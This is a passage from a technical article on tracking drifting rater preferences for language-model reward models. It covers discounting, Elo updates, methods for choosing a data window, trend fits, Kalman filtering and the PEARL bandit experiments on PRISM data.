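where the sum runs over pairs and hᵢⱼ is the weighted information from comparing i with j. Suppose two groups of language models last met 52 weeks ago, but raters compare the models within each group every week. If uᵢ is 1 in one group and 0 in the other, only the old meetings contribute, so the gap between the groups has a mean age of 52 weeks at every γ. Stronger discounting makes the scores within each group more current but can't do the same for the difference between the groups.

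A penalty on large parameters also guarantees a finite fit, and Son and colleagues include one in their theory for this reason. The penalty adds λ to the information in every direction and pulls the estimate towards zero by a fraction λ/(h + λ), where h is the information from the data in that direction. In the six-week window above, h is 147 for coding and 3 for poems. With λ = 1, the coding gap shrinks by 0.7% and the poem gap by a quarter. The model would therefore be most likely to predict indifference where raters had made the fewest comparisons.

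Tian and colleagues use a different estimator with a similar safeguard. Their estimator is a random walk among the options, which moves from one option to another more often if the second has usually beaten the first. An option's score is the share of time the walk spends there. A small chance of jumping to any option at random keeps the walk from getting stuck and pulls all the scores slightly towards equality.

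The two papers recommend different amounts of smoothing because they make different assumptions about the drift. Bong and colleagues assume only a maximum rate of change in the win probabilities. Apart from logarithms, their best smoothing width is proportional to (NM)^(−1/3), where M is now the number of comparisons per pair over the whole record, and the error shrinks at the same rate. Their bound also includes a term for how unevenly the options are compared with each other, which more data doesn't remove unless the schedule evens out. Tian and colleagues assume that scores follow smooth curves. With symmetric weights, the effects of drift in earlier and later comparisons then nearly cancel, leaving a bias proportional to the square of the width. Their best width is proportional to (NM)^(−1/5) and the error to (NM)^(−2/5), so eight times as much data divides the error by 2.3 instead of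 2. That advantage applies only inside the record. At the latest date all the data comes from one side, so the bias is again proportional to the width, and the best width and the error are both proportional to (NM)^(−1/3).

### Elo ratings as discounting

A discounted logistic fit is expensive to keep up to date. According to *Exponentially Weighted Moving Models*, an exact update from a few stored totals is possible only for quadratic losses, so a logistic fit generally needs the whole record each time. The paper's approximation stores a fixed window of data and replaces everything older with a quadratic function. Elo ratings use a much cheaper update. After each game,

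new rating = old rating + K(y − p),

where y is the result, p is the probability that the ratings predicted and K is a constant. *Understanding and Pushing the Limits of the Elo Rating Algorithm* (2019) derives this rule as a single gradient step on the likelihood of the latest game.

Suppose a player's true strength is θ and the current rating is r, both in log-odds, and the opponents' ratings are accurate. Then y − p is about v(θ − r) + ε, where v is again p(1 − p), and the update becomes

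new r ≈ (1 − Kv)·r + Kv·(θ + ε/v).

This is an exponential average with γ = 1 − Kv per game. Between evenly matched players, v is one quarter, so γ is 1 − K/4. If two such players only play each other, both ratings move after each game, so the gap between them has γ = 1 − K/2. In a lopsided match, v is smaller and past results lose weight more slowly. At odds of 95 to 5, a game discounts them only about a fifth as much as a game between equals.

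*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives the usual range of K as about 0.06 to 0.23 in log-odds, or 10 to 40 points on the chess scale. Against evenly matched opponents, the weight of an old result halves in about 48 games at the lowest K and 12 at the highest. The effective number of games is about 138 at the lowest K and 34 at the highest, so even if a player's strength never changed, the rating would have a standard error of about 30 and 60 points, respectively. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) accordingly describes the ratings as a random process with an equilibrium distribution.

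Summing the updates shows that the average of y − p over m games equals the rating's total movement divided by Km. If the rating stays within fixed limits, the average prediction error therefore goes to zero as m grows, however the results are generated. *Gradient Equilibrium in Online Learning* (2025) proves a general version and confirms it on Chatbot Arena votes. But this average covers the whole record, so errors from a rise and a later fall can cancel. Under a steady rise of δ per game, the rating keeps moving and the average error stays at δ/K.

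A step that shrinks over time brings the estimate closer to pooling. If K is 4/m at game m, the update near even odds is a plain average of all results so far. *Empirical parameterization of the Elo Rating System* (2025) lowers K in stages as a player completes more games, so that newcomers' ratings adjust quickly and experienced players' ratings are stable. An experienced player's rating then also takes longer to reflect a real change. On the Arena votes, shrinking steps made the scores much smoother, but the average error fell more slowly than with constant steps.

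The best step can also depend on whether the analyst wants accurate values or only an accurate ranking. In one simulation in *Estimating abilities with an Elo-informed growth model* (2024), K = 1.3 gave the most accurate ability estimates, but K = 0.6 gave the most accurate ranking. This is probably because a lag shared by everyone makes all the values wrong without changing their order, so a smaller step, which adds lag but reduces noise, can improve the ranking.

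Elo discounts old results by the number of comparisons made since, not by calendar time. In the running example, updating the gap directly with K = 0.013 after each comparison gives the best weekly factor, 0.72. The smallest K normally used in chess, 0.06, would give 0.23. If volume doubled to 200 comparisons a week, K = 0.013 would give a weekly factor of 0.52, although the best factor would fall only to about 0.67.

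A constant step discounts old data only as new comparisons arrive, so old data keeps most of its weight when comparisons become rare. Poems had 40 comparisons in the last 20 weeks, so a separate Elo estimate for poems with K = 0.013 would still have 88% of its weight on data from before then. Discounting by calendar time with γ = 0.72 a week would put only 3% of the weight on that older data, but the effective sample would be 13 comparisons and the standard error 0.55.

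## Choosing the window when the drift rate is unknown

The cube-root law gives six weeks as the best window in the running example, but only because we know the gap drifts by 0.02 a week. An analyst with a real record has to estimate the drift rate, or the window itself, from the same noisy choices. Drift within the best window is too small to detect, so the analyst has to look further back, where the rate may have been different. Analysts can test candidate windows on later data, estimate the drift rate directly, compare long windows with shorter ones, or adjust the rate of forgetting as prediction errors come in.

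### Testing windows on the next period

To test a window of w weeks, the analyst picks a past week, fits the model to the w weeks up to that point and checks how well it predicts the next week's choices. The usual measure is log loss, which is minus the average log of the probability the model gave to the raters' choices. The analyst repeats this for many past weeks and every candidate w, and keeps the w with the lowest average loss. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (Li, Lyu and Wang, 2026) reports that Pesaran and Timmermann proposed choosing windows by cross-validation in 2007, and that they also proposed averaging the forecasts from several windows.

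The test data must come from after the training data. Machine-learning practitioners often hold out a random tenth of the record instead, which favours pooling. A random tenth has the same mix of dates as the rest, so the fit that best describes the record's average also best predicts the held-out data. In the running example, the two kinds of test lead to opposite choices.

| Fit | Predicted share for the second style | Log loss on a random tenth of the record | Log loss on week 105 |
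|---|---|---|---|
| Pool | 38% | 0.664 | 0.785 |
| Window, w = 6 | 61% | 0.772 | 0.661 |

Next-period tests quickly rule out very bad windows but are slow to separate good ones. The expected difference in log loss between the 6-week and 52-week windows is about 0.03 per comparison, which exceeds twice its standard error after about 200 test comparisons, or two weeks of data. The difference between the 6-week and 12-week windows is only 0.001, and it takes more than 6,000 test comparisons, or over a year of data, to reach the same threshold. Choosing the 12-week window by mistake would raise the root mean squared error by about 30%.

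The analyst also has to choose a second window, the number of past weeks of test scores to average. Scores from the latest week alone are noisy, and scores from two years ago may reflect a different rate of drift. To study this problem, Han and colleagues used weekly samples of machine-learning preprints to estimate the share that dealt with deep learning, choosing among training windows of 1 to 256 weeks. The average squared error was 0.0067 when they compared these windows on the latest week's test data alone, 0.0017 when they used 64 weeks of test data, and 0.0024 when an adaptive rule chose the number of weeks. For apartment prices in Dubai, which changed more abruptly, 4 months of test data worked better than 64, and the adaptive rule came close to the best fixed choice.

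### Estimating the drift rate

Jagerman and colleagues estimate the drift rate from two moving averages, one for now and one for s periods ago. They divide the difference between the averages by s, and then choose the window that minimises

λ · (δ̂(w − 1)/2)² + variance,

where δ̂ is the estimated drift rate and λ sets how much the lag counts. With λ = 1, this is an estimate of the mean squared error, and its minimum follows the cube-root law.

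Suppose the analyst in the running example compares the average gap over the last s weeks with the average over the s weeks before. The standard error of δ̂ is then (0.2/s)·√(2/s). For s = 6 it is 0.019, nearly as large as the drift itself. For s = 13 it is 0.006, so δ̂ usually falls between 0.014 and 0.026, which gives a window of five to seven weeks. The estimate from such a window is almost as accurate as one from a window of the best length. The method works well here because the drift has been steady for at least half a year. If the gap had risen and then fallen back, the two averages could agree, and the analyst would conclude that old data was safe to use.

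The method has more trouble when there is no drift. Noise still makes δ̂ differ from zero, and the formula shortens the window just as it would for real drift. Putting the typical size of this noise into the cube-root law gives a window of exactly s weeks, however long the record is. With s = 13, the analyst would use 13 weeks of data when all 104 were equally good, and the standard error would be 2.8 times as large as with the full record. A larger s reduces this problem but makes δ̂ slower to reflect a change in the drift rate.

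This may be why Jagerman and colleagues used very small values of λ, between 0.00001 and 0.00005. The best window is proportional to λ^(−1/3), so λ = 0.00005 makes it about 27 times as long as the plain formula would. They chose λ and s by searching for the settings with the smallest error against the true rewards, which they knew because they had simulated the changes in preference. With those settings, the adaptive estimators performed about the same under drift as well-tuned fixed ones. An analyst with real data doesn't know the true rewards and would have to tune λ and s some other way, for instance by checking how well each setting predicts the next period.

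### Comparing long windows with shorter ones

An analyst can also choose a window without an estimate of the drift rate, which Mazzetto and Upfal describe as often impossible to obtain. If the preference has moved, a long window and a short one will give different estimates. If the difference is no larger than noise could explain, the analyst can keep using the longer window.

Suppose the analyst in the running example considers windows of 3, 6, 12, 24 and 52 weeks. They reject a window if its estimate differs from that of any shorter window by more than twice the sum of their standard errors, and use the longest window that passes. The table gives the expected values and the comparisons that involve the 24-week window.

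| Window | Lag bias | Standard error | Root mean squared error | Gap from the 24-week estimate | Allowed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 0.02 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| 6 weeks | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| 12 weeks | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.20 |
| 24 weeks | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.23 | – | – |
| 52 weeks | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.28 | 0.14 |

The 24-week window passes against all three shorter ones, and the 52-week window fails against the 24-week one, so the rule picks 24 weeks. That window has about 2.4 times the error of the best window. With random variation included, the rule picks 24 weeks about 73% of the time and 12 weeks in nearly all other cases.

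The rule tends to choose windows that are too long because it allows a lag of several standard errors, whereas the lag at the best length is less than one standard error. But any longer window that passes must give an estimate within the allowed gap of the six-week estimate, so it can't be much worse than the six-week window.

Adding the two standard errors also makes the test more lenient than it looks. The six latest weeks are part of the 24-week window, so the two estimates share some of their noise. Their difference has a standard deviation of 0.07, while the standard errors add up to 0.12. If the analyst allowed twice the true standard deviation, the 24-week window would fail and the rule would pick 12 weeks, with an error only 30% above the minimum. But each comparison would have about a 5% chance of rejecting a window when nothing had changed.

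### The oracle guarantee

Han and colleagues penalise windows instead of rejecting them. Their method estimates an average, such as the share of raters who prefer the second style. Each window w has a noise allowance u(w), which its random error stays within with high probability. To find the penalty g(w), the method takes the gap between window w's estimate and each shorter window's estimate, then subtracts both windows' allowances. The penalty is the largest result, or zero if none is positive. The method picks the window with the smallest g(w) + u(w).

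Its guarantee is an oracle inequality, meaning that it compares the method with someone who knew the drift in advance. Let b(w) be the largest difference between the present share and the true share in any week of the window. If every window's estimate is within b(w) + u(w) of the present share, the error of the chosen estimate is at most

3 · min [b(w) + u(w)],

where the minimum runs over all windows.

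The factor 3 comes from comparing the chosen window ŵ with any other window w. Suppose first that ŵ is longer. By the definition of the penalty, the estimates from ŵ and w differ by at most g(ŵ) + u(ŵ) + u(w). Since ŵ has the smallest score, g(ŵ) + u(ŵ) is at most g(w) + u(w). The penalty g(w) is at most 2b(w), because any gap beyond the noise allowances must come from movement within the window. The two estimates therefore differ by at most 2b(w) + 2u(w). The estimate from w is within b(w) + u(w) of the truth, so the estimate from ŵ is within 3b(w) + 3u(w) of it. A similar argument covers the case where ŵ is shorter.

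The noise allowance contains further constants, and it has to hold for every window at once. For choices scored 0 or 1, the full statement is that with probability at least 1 − ε the error is at most

3 · min [3√L · b(w) + √(2vL/N) + 10L/N], with L = log(6T/ε).

Here N is the number of comparisons in the window, v is the average of p(1 − p) over those comparisons, and T is the number of periods in the record.

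In the running example with ε = 0.05, L is 9.4. The bound multiplies b(w) by 28 and the standard error by 13, and its smallest value is 137 percentage points. Shares can't differ by more than 100 points, so the bound is uninformative here. With 10,000 comparisons a week instead of 100, it falls to about 9 points, but the latest week alone would then have a standard error of only half a point. The benchmark is also lenient because it uses b(w), the largest displacement in the window, which under steady drift is twice the lag bias.

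The guarantee shows that, up to logarithmic factors, the method achieves the best possible rate under a limit on drift speed, even if the analyst doesn't know the limit. The method also adapts to the path the preference takes. Suppose the share alternately rises and falls by half a point each week. A window based on the maximum speed would still be six weeks long. But because the share is never more than half a point from its present value, b(w) stays small even for the whole record, and the comparison rule can use all of it.

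### How the threshold affects the choice

Mazzetto and Upfal compare fewer windows. They start with the latest observation and keep doubling the sample while the estimates from the latest r and 2r observations differ by no more than four times a noise allowance. A record of 10,400 comparisons needs at most 13 doublings. With so few candidate windows, the logarithm of a logarithm replaces the logarithm of T in the guarantee, but the proof multiplies the noise allowance by 21. For a family of classifiers, the analyst must find the largest disagreement between the two samples over the whole family. Flipping the labels of the newer half of the data and training a classifier on the result gives this value, but this is practical only if the analyst can find the best classifier exactly or nearly so.

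In a full reward model, two sets of parameters can look far apart and make almost the same predictions, so Huang and Wang (2025), in *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity*, compare losses instead of parameters. They fit the model to a long window and to a shorter one, and evaluate both fits on the data in the shorter window. They reject the long window if its fit has a loss higher by more than a threshold, and use the longest window that passes against all shorter ones. Their theory covers logistic regression, among other cases, with a threshold proportional to the number of parameters divided by the number of comparisons in the shorter window. To save computation, a faster version permanently discards the data before a detected change. A false alarm then throws away useful data, and the window can grow back by only one period at a time.

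The constant in front of the threshold depends on the noise level and the units of the loss. Huang and Wang set it by hand, at 0.3 and 0.5 in simulations, at 5 for nurse staffing in New York emergency departments, and at 10 for electricity demand in the Australian state of Victoria. With these settings, their method beat every fixed window they tried on the staffing data, by 3% to 64% of the cost, and about matched the best fixed window on the electricity data.

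Li and colleagues set the threshold from the data. They draw many random resamples from the shorter window, refit the model to each and record how much worse each refit does than the original fit on the window's own data. The threshold is the 90th percentile of these differences. If nothing has changed and both windows are large, with the longer one much larger than the shorter, a single comparison raises a false alarm about 10% of the time. A long window has to pass many comparisons, so its total risk of false rejection is higher. In a simulation of 2,000 observations whose mean jumped halfway through, they forecast the 95th percentile. The mean squared error was 0.019 with their threshold, 0.028 with a fixed 250-observation window and 0.072 with Huang and Wang's threshold at a constant of 0.5.

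The next table shows the results of applying several thresholds to the running example, using expected values and every window length each rule allows. The last column gives the root mean squared error as a multiple of the six-week window's.

| Rule | Window chosen, in weeks | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling threshold at 90% | 19 | 1.9 |
| Loss comparison, constant 0.3 | 20 | 2.0 |
| Twice the summed standard errors | 29 | 3.0 |
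| Penalised windows, settings from the experiments | 33 | 3.4 |
| Penalised windows, settings from the guarantee | 57 | 5.9 |
| Loss comparison, constant 10 | 66 | 6.8 |
| Doubling, constants from the proof | 82 | 8.5 |

The settings that make the guarantees provable produce windows so long that the estimates rank the two styles in the wrong order. Han and colleagues used much smaller allowances in their experiments, about 2.4 standard errors per window. An analyst with a few hundred comparisons a week should do the same, although the formal guarantee then no longer applies.

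### Adjusting forgetting from prediction errors

A discounted estimate can also adjust the length of its memory as data arrive. When its predictions get worse because it has fallen behind, it can discount old data faster. Engineers have used this idea in regression since at least 1981. According to Singh, the older methods can diverge when the memory becomes shorter than the number of features.

Singh's own method keeps two running averages of the squared prediction error, a fast one over about 30 observations and a slow one over about 20,000. The slow average measures the normal error, so subtracting it from the fast average estimates the recent excess. Subtracting the part of that excess that comes from noise in the fit leaves the squared lag. Under steady drift the lag is close to δ/(1 − γ), so multiplying the squared lag by (1 − γ)² gives an estimate of δ². The method puts this estimate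 into the cube-root law to compute a new γ every 10 observations, and keeps the memory, 1/(1 − γ), between 20 and 2,000 observations.

If a steady drift lasts much longer than the slow average's memory, both averages contain the same lag. Their difference then understates the drift, so the method discounts old data too slowly.

Choices between two answers cause a further difficulty because their noise depends on the preference being estimated. The expected squared error of a prediction p̂ is p(1 − p) + (p − p̂)². In the running example, the first term rises from 0.14 in week 1 to 0.25 in week 79, as raters become evenly split. The lag of a 26-week window in week 104 adds only 0.004. A method based on squared errors would therefore react mainly to changes in how divided the raters were.

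The signed error, y − p̂, is a better signal for a single pair. Its average is zero if the estimate is up to date and equals the lag otherwise. The 26-week window's lag of 6.1 points would exceed two standard errors after about 250 comparisons. In a full reward model, signed errors on different kinds of prompts can cancel, so the analyst would have to average them separately for each kind.

### Changes that no rule can detect

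Suppose the gap jumped by D some m weeks ago, and the analyst compares a window of w weeks with the data since the jump. Li and colleagues give the chance of rejecting the long window when the observations are normally distributed, which is a good approximation for weekly estimates. With 100 comparisons a week, the two estimates differ on average by D(w − m)/w, with a standard deviation of

((w − m)/w) · √(0.04/(w − m) + 0.04/m).

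The table shows how often this comparison would reject a 52-week window if the analyst again allowed twice the summed standard errors.

| Jump in the gap | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 12 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 1% | under 1% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 4% | 3% |
| 0.2 | 10% | 23% | 37% |
| 0.5 | 57% | 98% | over 99% |

Missing the smallest jump does little harm at first. Four weeks after a jump of 0.1, the 52-week window is about as accurate as the four weeks of new data alone. Four weeks after a jump of 0.2, the window has nearly twice the error of the new data, and the test still misses the jump more than three-quarters of the time.

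A stricter threshold would catch more jumps but raise more false alarms, and no rule can avoid the problem entirely, as Mazzetto and Upfal prove for binary classification. Suppose there is a known limit on how far the preference may have moved at each age of the data. For any learning method, some pattern of change within those limits produces, with probability at least one in eight, an error of at least a fixed fraction of the best balance between noise and drift. This holds when that balance is below one third. A better rule can therefore improve only the constants and logarithmic factors.

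Very recent changes are the hardest to detect, even when they are large. A jump of 0.5 that happened yesterday has affected only about 14 comparisons, and an estimate from those has a standard error of about 0.5. Detecting a jump of size D with 90% probability, using a threshold of two standard errors, takes roughly 43/D² new comparisons, or about 170 for a jump of 0.5 and 1,100 for a jump of 0.2. An analyst who knows the size and date of a 0.5 jump needs only about 16 new comparisons before dropping the old data. Outside information, such as the date of a news event that probably changed people's minds, can therefore remove most of the wait.

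## Reducing lag without shortening the window

A shorter window reduces lag by discarding data. An analyst who knows something about how the preference changes can instead keep the old comparisons and correct for their age. The analyst can fit a trend, model the drift, or identify which preferences have changed and discard old comparisons only for those. Any of these methods can do worse than a plain window if its assumptions about the drift are wrong.

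### Fitting a trend inside the window

An ordinary window treats the gap as constant, while a trend fit models it as a straight line, θ − δa, where a is the comparison's age. The fit estimates θ and δ and reports θ, the gap at age 0. In a logistic regression, this only requires adding each comparison's age as a feature. In a full reward model, every parameter gets its own slope, which doubles the number of parameters. *Local Polynomial Estimation of Time-Varying Parameters in Nonlinear Models* (Kristensen and Lee, 2019) develops the theory for likelihood models in general.

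Suppose each week of a w-week window gives an estimated gap with variance σ²/n. The least-squares line through these points has the value

θ̂ = average gap + δ̂ · (w − 1)/2

at age 0. The average lags by δ(w − 1)/2, and the second term adds that amount back, so under steady drift there is no lag. The errors in the average and in δ̂ are uncorrelated, so their variances add. The variance of δ̂ is 12σ²/(nw(w² − 1)), and multiplying it by (w − 1)²/4 gives the second part of

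variance = σ²/(nw) · [1 + 3(w − 1)/(w + 1)].

In a long window, adding a trend raises the variance to close to 4σ²/(nw), four times that of the ordinary fit, so the standard error doubles. Kristensen and Lee's formula for the end of a record gives the same factor when the weights are equal. With exponential weights, adding a trend multiplies the variance by about 2.5.

The trend fit is a weighted average of the weekly gaps. Its weights fall linearly from about 4/w for the latest week to about −2/w for the oldest. The oldest third of the window has negative weights, which bring the mean age down to zero.

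In the running example, adding a trend to the 26-week window removes a lag of 0.25 and raises the standard error from 0.04 to 0.08. The best ordinary window, six weeks, has an error of 0.10. Fitting a trend to all 104 weeks lowers the error to 0.04. But adding a trend to the six-week window would raise its error from 0.10 to 0.14, because the lag there is smaller than the noise. For a given window, a trend reduces the error only if the lag exceeds about 1.7 standard errors of the ordinary fit.

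If the drift stops, the fitted line keeps part of its old slope for a while and overshoots. After m weeks without drift, the estimate is too high by

δm(w − m)(w − m − 1) / (w(w + 1)).

For the 26-week window, the overshoot peaks at 0.07 eight or nine weeks after the preference stops rising. If the preference instead falls as fast as it rose, the overshoot is twice as large. After a small upward jump in the preference, the estimate reaches the new level in nine weeks but keeps rising, and by week 17 it is too high by 31% of the jump.

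The table shows root mean squared errors in three versions of the running example, with the noise of evenly split votes.

| Fit | Drift continues | Drift stopped 8 weeks ago | Drift reversed 8 weeks ago |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 6 weeks | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ordinary, 26 weeks | 0.25 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Trend, 26 weeks | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Trend, 104 weeks | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.27 |

The ordinary 26-week window does well after the reversal only because its higher and lower weeks happen to average out near the current value. The six-week window is the safest choice for an analyst who can't tell which column applies.

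An analyst can also extend the trend line to a future date, to allow for a delay before anyone uses the estimate. Half a year ahead, the 26-week trend has a standard error of 0.21 and no bias if the drift continues, whereas the ordinary window would be 0.77 too low. But if the drift stopped on the day of the last comparison, the extrapolation would be 0.52 too high and the ordinary window 0.25 too low.

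Fitting a trend can help even when the drift isn't a straight line. If the preference follows a smooth curve, Kristensen and Lee show that the bias of a trend fit at the latest date shrinks with the square of the window length, instead of in proportion to it. At the best window lengths, extra data then reduces the error at the latest date as fast as it does at dates inside the record. Under random-walk drift, by contrast, past movement doesn't help predict the next step. The best window for a trend fit is then about three times as long as the best window for an ordinary estimate, and the trend fit's mean squared error is still 26% larger.

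### Modelling the drift

A state-space model assumes that the preference changes over time by a stated rule and that the analyst sees it only through noisy choices. Duffield, Power and Rimella (2023), in *A State-Space Perspective on Modelling and Inference for Online Skill Rating*, model players' skills this way. They distinguish filtering, which estimates the present from the data so far, from smoothing, which uses later data to revise estimates of the past.

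For a random walk with Gaussian noise, the best filter is the Kalman filter. Write r for σ²/n, the noise variance of one week's estimate x. Each week the filter does the following:

1. It starts from the previous estimate, whose error variance is P.
2. It moves that estimate towards x by a fraction K = P/(P + r), known as the gain. This is the best compromise between the two, and it reduces the error variance to Kr.
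3. It adds q to the variance, since the preference takes another random step before the next week's data arrive.

On a long record the variance settles at P = Kr + q. Combining this with the formula for K gives

K² = (q/r)(1 − K).

The new estimate is (1 − K) times the old one plus K times x, which is exponential discounting with γ = 1 − K. The equation for K is equivalent to the formula for the best discount factor under random-walk drift. Donker van Heel and Shephard derive the equivalence this way, and *Causal adaptive intensity estimation for non-stationary point processes* (2026) uses it to convert the gain K into a memory length of −1/log(1 − K) periods. With 100 comparisons a week and typical weekly steps of 0.02, K is 0.095, γ is 0.905 and the memory length is 10 weeks.

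On a long record with constant volume, the filter's estimate is no better than that of well-tuned discounting, but its standard error is better. The usual formula covers only the noise in the choices, while Kr also includes the error from drift. In this example the filter's standard error is 0.062, which is correct if q is correct.

The filter also reduces the weight on old data faster when more new data arrives. In the earlier example with 98 comparisons of coding answers a week and two of poems, random steps of 0.02 would give a gain of 0.094 for coding and 0.014 for poems. The weight on past data would therefore fall by about 9% a week for coding and 1% for poems. At the start of a record, the filter stays closer to pooling than discounting does. Donker van Heel and Shephard find that this difference lasts longest when the drift is slow.

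The log-odds of 100 choices are nearly Gaussian, but individual choices are not. When a week has only two choices, as with the poems, the filter must use the likelihood of each choice instead. Duffield and colleagues note that exact calculation is mostly limited to Gaussian models and small discrete ones. Most rating systems also treat the errors in different players' ratings as independent, to keep the computation manageable. *Simplified Kalman filter for online rating* (2021) uses a general filter of this type to derive new rating algorithms and to compare Elo with Glicko and TrueSkill, two systems that also track how uncertain each rating is.

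The analyst still has to find q, usually by choosing the value that makes the record most probable. That probability is a product of one-step predictions, so each value is judged by how well it predicts each period's choices from the earlier ones. This seems to work fairly well. In Singh's simulations of drifting regressions, a Kalman filter with estimated noise was the strongest of the existing methods that received no information about the true drift.

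A good estimate of q doesn't help if the preference isn't a random walk. In the running example, the filter above would lag by 0.19, about three times its stated standard error. Adding the drift rate to the model as a second hidden quantity removes the lag, but brings back the extra noise and the overshoot of a trend fit.

### Estimating past preferences

Later data improve estimates of the past. For a date well inside the record, a smoother combines the estimate from a filter run forwards over earlier comparisons with the estimate from a second filter run backwards over later ones. If q is small, the two estimates are about equally informative, so the variance is nearly half that of the forward filter alone. Donker van Heel and Shephard's weights show the same effect. With γ = 0.905, the one-sided weights add up to 10.5 weeks of data and the two-sided weights to 20.

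In the random-walk example, the standard error for a given week is 0.062 when that week is the latest. It falls to 0.053 four weeks later and 0.046 after thirteen weeks, then levels off at 0.045. Under steady drift, the smoother also has almost no lag inside the record. Smoothing therefore helps a developer who wants to know what raters preferred last spring, or whose target time is the start of the record, but it can't improve estimates of the present because there is no later data to use.

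### Combining a fast and a slow average

Some preferences move around a stable long-run level, so a long average helps estimate their present value even though most of its data are old. Suppose the gap is typically 0.2 away from a precisely known long-run average, and recent data estimate its present value with a standard error of 0.1. The best weighted average of the two gives the long-run average a weight of 0.1²/(0.1² + 0.2²), or 20%, and its mean squared error is a fifth lower than that of the recent estimate alone. If the gap is typically only 0.1 away, the best weight is one half and the mean squared error halves.

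Iigaya, Ahmadian and colleagues, in *Deviation from the matching law reflects an optimal strategy* (2019), found signs of such a combination in two monkeys. The monkeys chose between a red and a green target, which gave fruit juice at different rates. The rates changed without warning about every 100 trials. Under this reward schedule, if the rates had been constant and known, the monkeys would have done best by matching, which means choosing each colour in proportion to the rewards it gave. Both monkeys chose the poorer target more often than that. A slow average of past rewards would have this effect, because the two rates were roughly equal in the long run and so the average pulls the estimates towards equality.

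In the paper's model, a fast average follows each change but fluctuates a lot, while a slow average is steady but biased. The best weight on the slow average is smaller when rates change more often. The monkeys' behaviour showed the same trade-off. Their choices varied less in sessions where they departed further from matching, with correlations of −0.65 and −0.72 for the two animals. They also collected more of the available rewards in those sessions, but these correlations were weak (0.29 and 0.28), and the second was not significant (p = 0.07).

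The model's fit to the choices was suggestive, but Iigaya and colleagues considered it inconclusive because any slowly changing bias would look like a slow average. They then measured how long an imbalance in past rewards affected later colour preferences. The effect lasted up to thousands of trials, and longer in periods when the monkeys departed further from matching. This is better evidence of a long memory, but it is correlational and comes from two animals.

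The experiment suited a slow average because the long-run rates were balanced. A preference that drifts steadily has no level to return to, so averaging over a long period adds lag. In the running example, giving the 104-week pool 10% of the weight and the six-week window the rest would triple the lag, from 0.05 to 0.15.

### Forgetting only what has changed

People may start to prefer shorter answers while still caring just as much about accuracy, but a window or a discount factor discards old evidence about both. Since 1984, engineers have avoided this in regression by using directional forgetting, which discards old information only in the directions where new data arrive. Singh's method applies a similar idea to its anchor. In directions where the data pull on the fit nine times as strongly as the anchor does, the anchor moves 90% of the way to the new fit. Where the data pull a ninth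 as strongly, it moves only 10% of the way.

These methods preserve well-established estimates that nobody has tested lately, but this helps only if the underlying preferences have stayed the same. If tastes in poems drifted while raters compared only coding answers, the old estimate for poems would be wrong and its stated uncertainty would still be small. A random-walk Kalman filter handles this case better because it adds uncertainty to every parameter each week.

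*PEARL*, a November 2026 paper by two Amazon researchers, uses prediction errors to decide where to forget old data. Its system picks one of several candidate answers for a user and sees only that answer's rating. A small neural network converts the user and the answer into 128 features and predicts the rating. A matrix records how much data the system has seen in each feature direction, and therefore how uncertain the prediction is. The system picks the answer with the highest total of predicted rating plus an exploration bonus, which is larger for answers with uncertain predictions and for users whose ratings it has recently predicted badly.

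In an ordinary system of this type, each rating reduces uncertainty and nothing raises it again. PEARL raises it when a prediction error exceeds the recent average for that user. It adds uncertainty along the feature direction of the mispredicted answer, in proportion to the squared error, up to its level before any data. The system then becomes more likely to try similar answers again.

The restored uncertainty affects only which answers the system tries. It doesn't change the weights in the fit, and the network is still trained on a sliding window of the latest 2,000 ratings. PEARL's estimates can improve only indirectly, because better choices produce more useful data. An analyst with a fixed record of comparisons can't get this benefit, because they can't choose what raters saw.

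The main test used PRISM, a dataset in which 1,500 people rated answers from 21 language models. The researchers kept the 5,011 interactions that had four candidate answers and a wide enough spread of ratings. They simulated changes in preference by training the network on part of the data and then reversing some users' ratings, so that those users' best answers became their worst. The table shows average rewards on a scale from 0 to 1 after ten passes through the data. "Greedy" means always picking the answer with the highest predicted rating.

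| Users with inverted ratings | PEARL | PEARL without restored uncertainty | Greedy | Random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.681 | – | 0.684 | 0.554 |
| 25% | 0.651 | 0.649 | 0.631 | 0.548 |
| 50% | 0.641 | 0.616 | 0.601 | 0.542 |
| 75% | 0.667 | 0.640 | 0.621 | 0.537 |

With half of the users inverted, sliding windows scored between 0.544 and 0.560, and discounting scored 0.581 or 0.614, depending on the factor. PEARL's advantage over uniform forgetting was therefore about 0.03 to 0.10. But the windows held only 200 to 1,000 interactions, less than one per user on average, and the longest window and the mildest discounting did best, so longer memories might have narrowed the gap. The mildest discounting also scored about the same as PEARL without restored uncertainty, so in that comparison uniform forgetting didn't improve the score and barely lowered it.

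PEARL's lead of 4.0 points over greedy choice comes from exploration. Ordinary exploration and the adjustment for each user's errors account for 1.5 points, and restoring uncertainty accounts for the other 2.5. Restoring it after every rating gave a score of 0.637, so restoring it only after surprising errors added just 0.4 points. Retraining the network on new ratings mattered more than any of these, raising the greedy system's score by 6.0 points over a network that was never updated.

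PEARL's lead over greedy choice also took time to appear. After one pass through the data, the two were statistically tied when half of the users had their ratings inverted, and greedy choice was ahead by 1.3 points when a quarter did. The later passes reused the same interactions, which real users wouldn't repeat. The simulation also inverted all of an affected user's ratings, so it tested whether the system could cope when only some users change, but did not directly test a user who changes one taste and keeps the rest.

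The advantage of selective forgetting almost disappeared when preferences changed gradually. In one test, three quarters of the users moved to the opposite ratings over three passes. Greedy choice led during the change, by 1.6 points after the first pass and 0.8 after the third. PEARL overtook it once preferences had settled and finished 3.6 points ahead, at 0.641 against 0.605. PEARL reached 0.639 even without restoring uncertainty, so selective forgetting contributed only 0.2 points of the final lead, and the rest came from trying a wider range of answers.

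## Experiments with drift built into the data

The true preferences behind real data are unknown, so researchers can't measure how far an estimate is from them. To measure the error, they usually start with real data, change the preferences on a schedule they choose, and compare each estimate with the preferences they set. In the tests of *PEARL*, for example, researchers inverted some users' ratings, so they knew whose preferences had changed.

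### A simulated user with changing tastes

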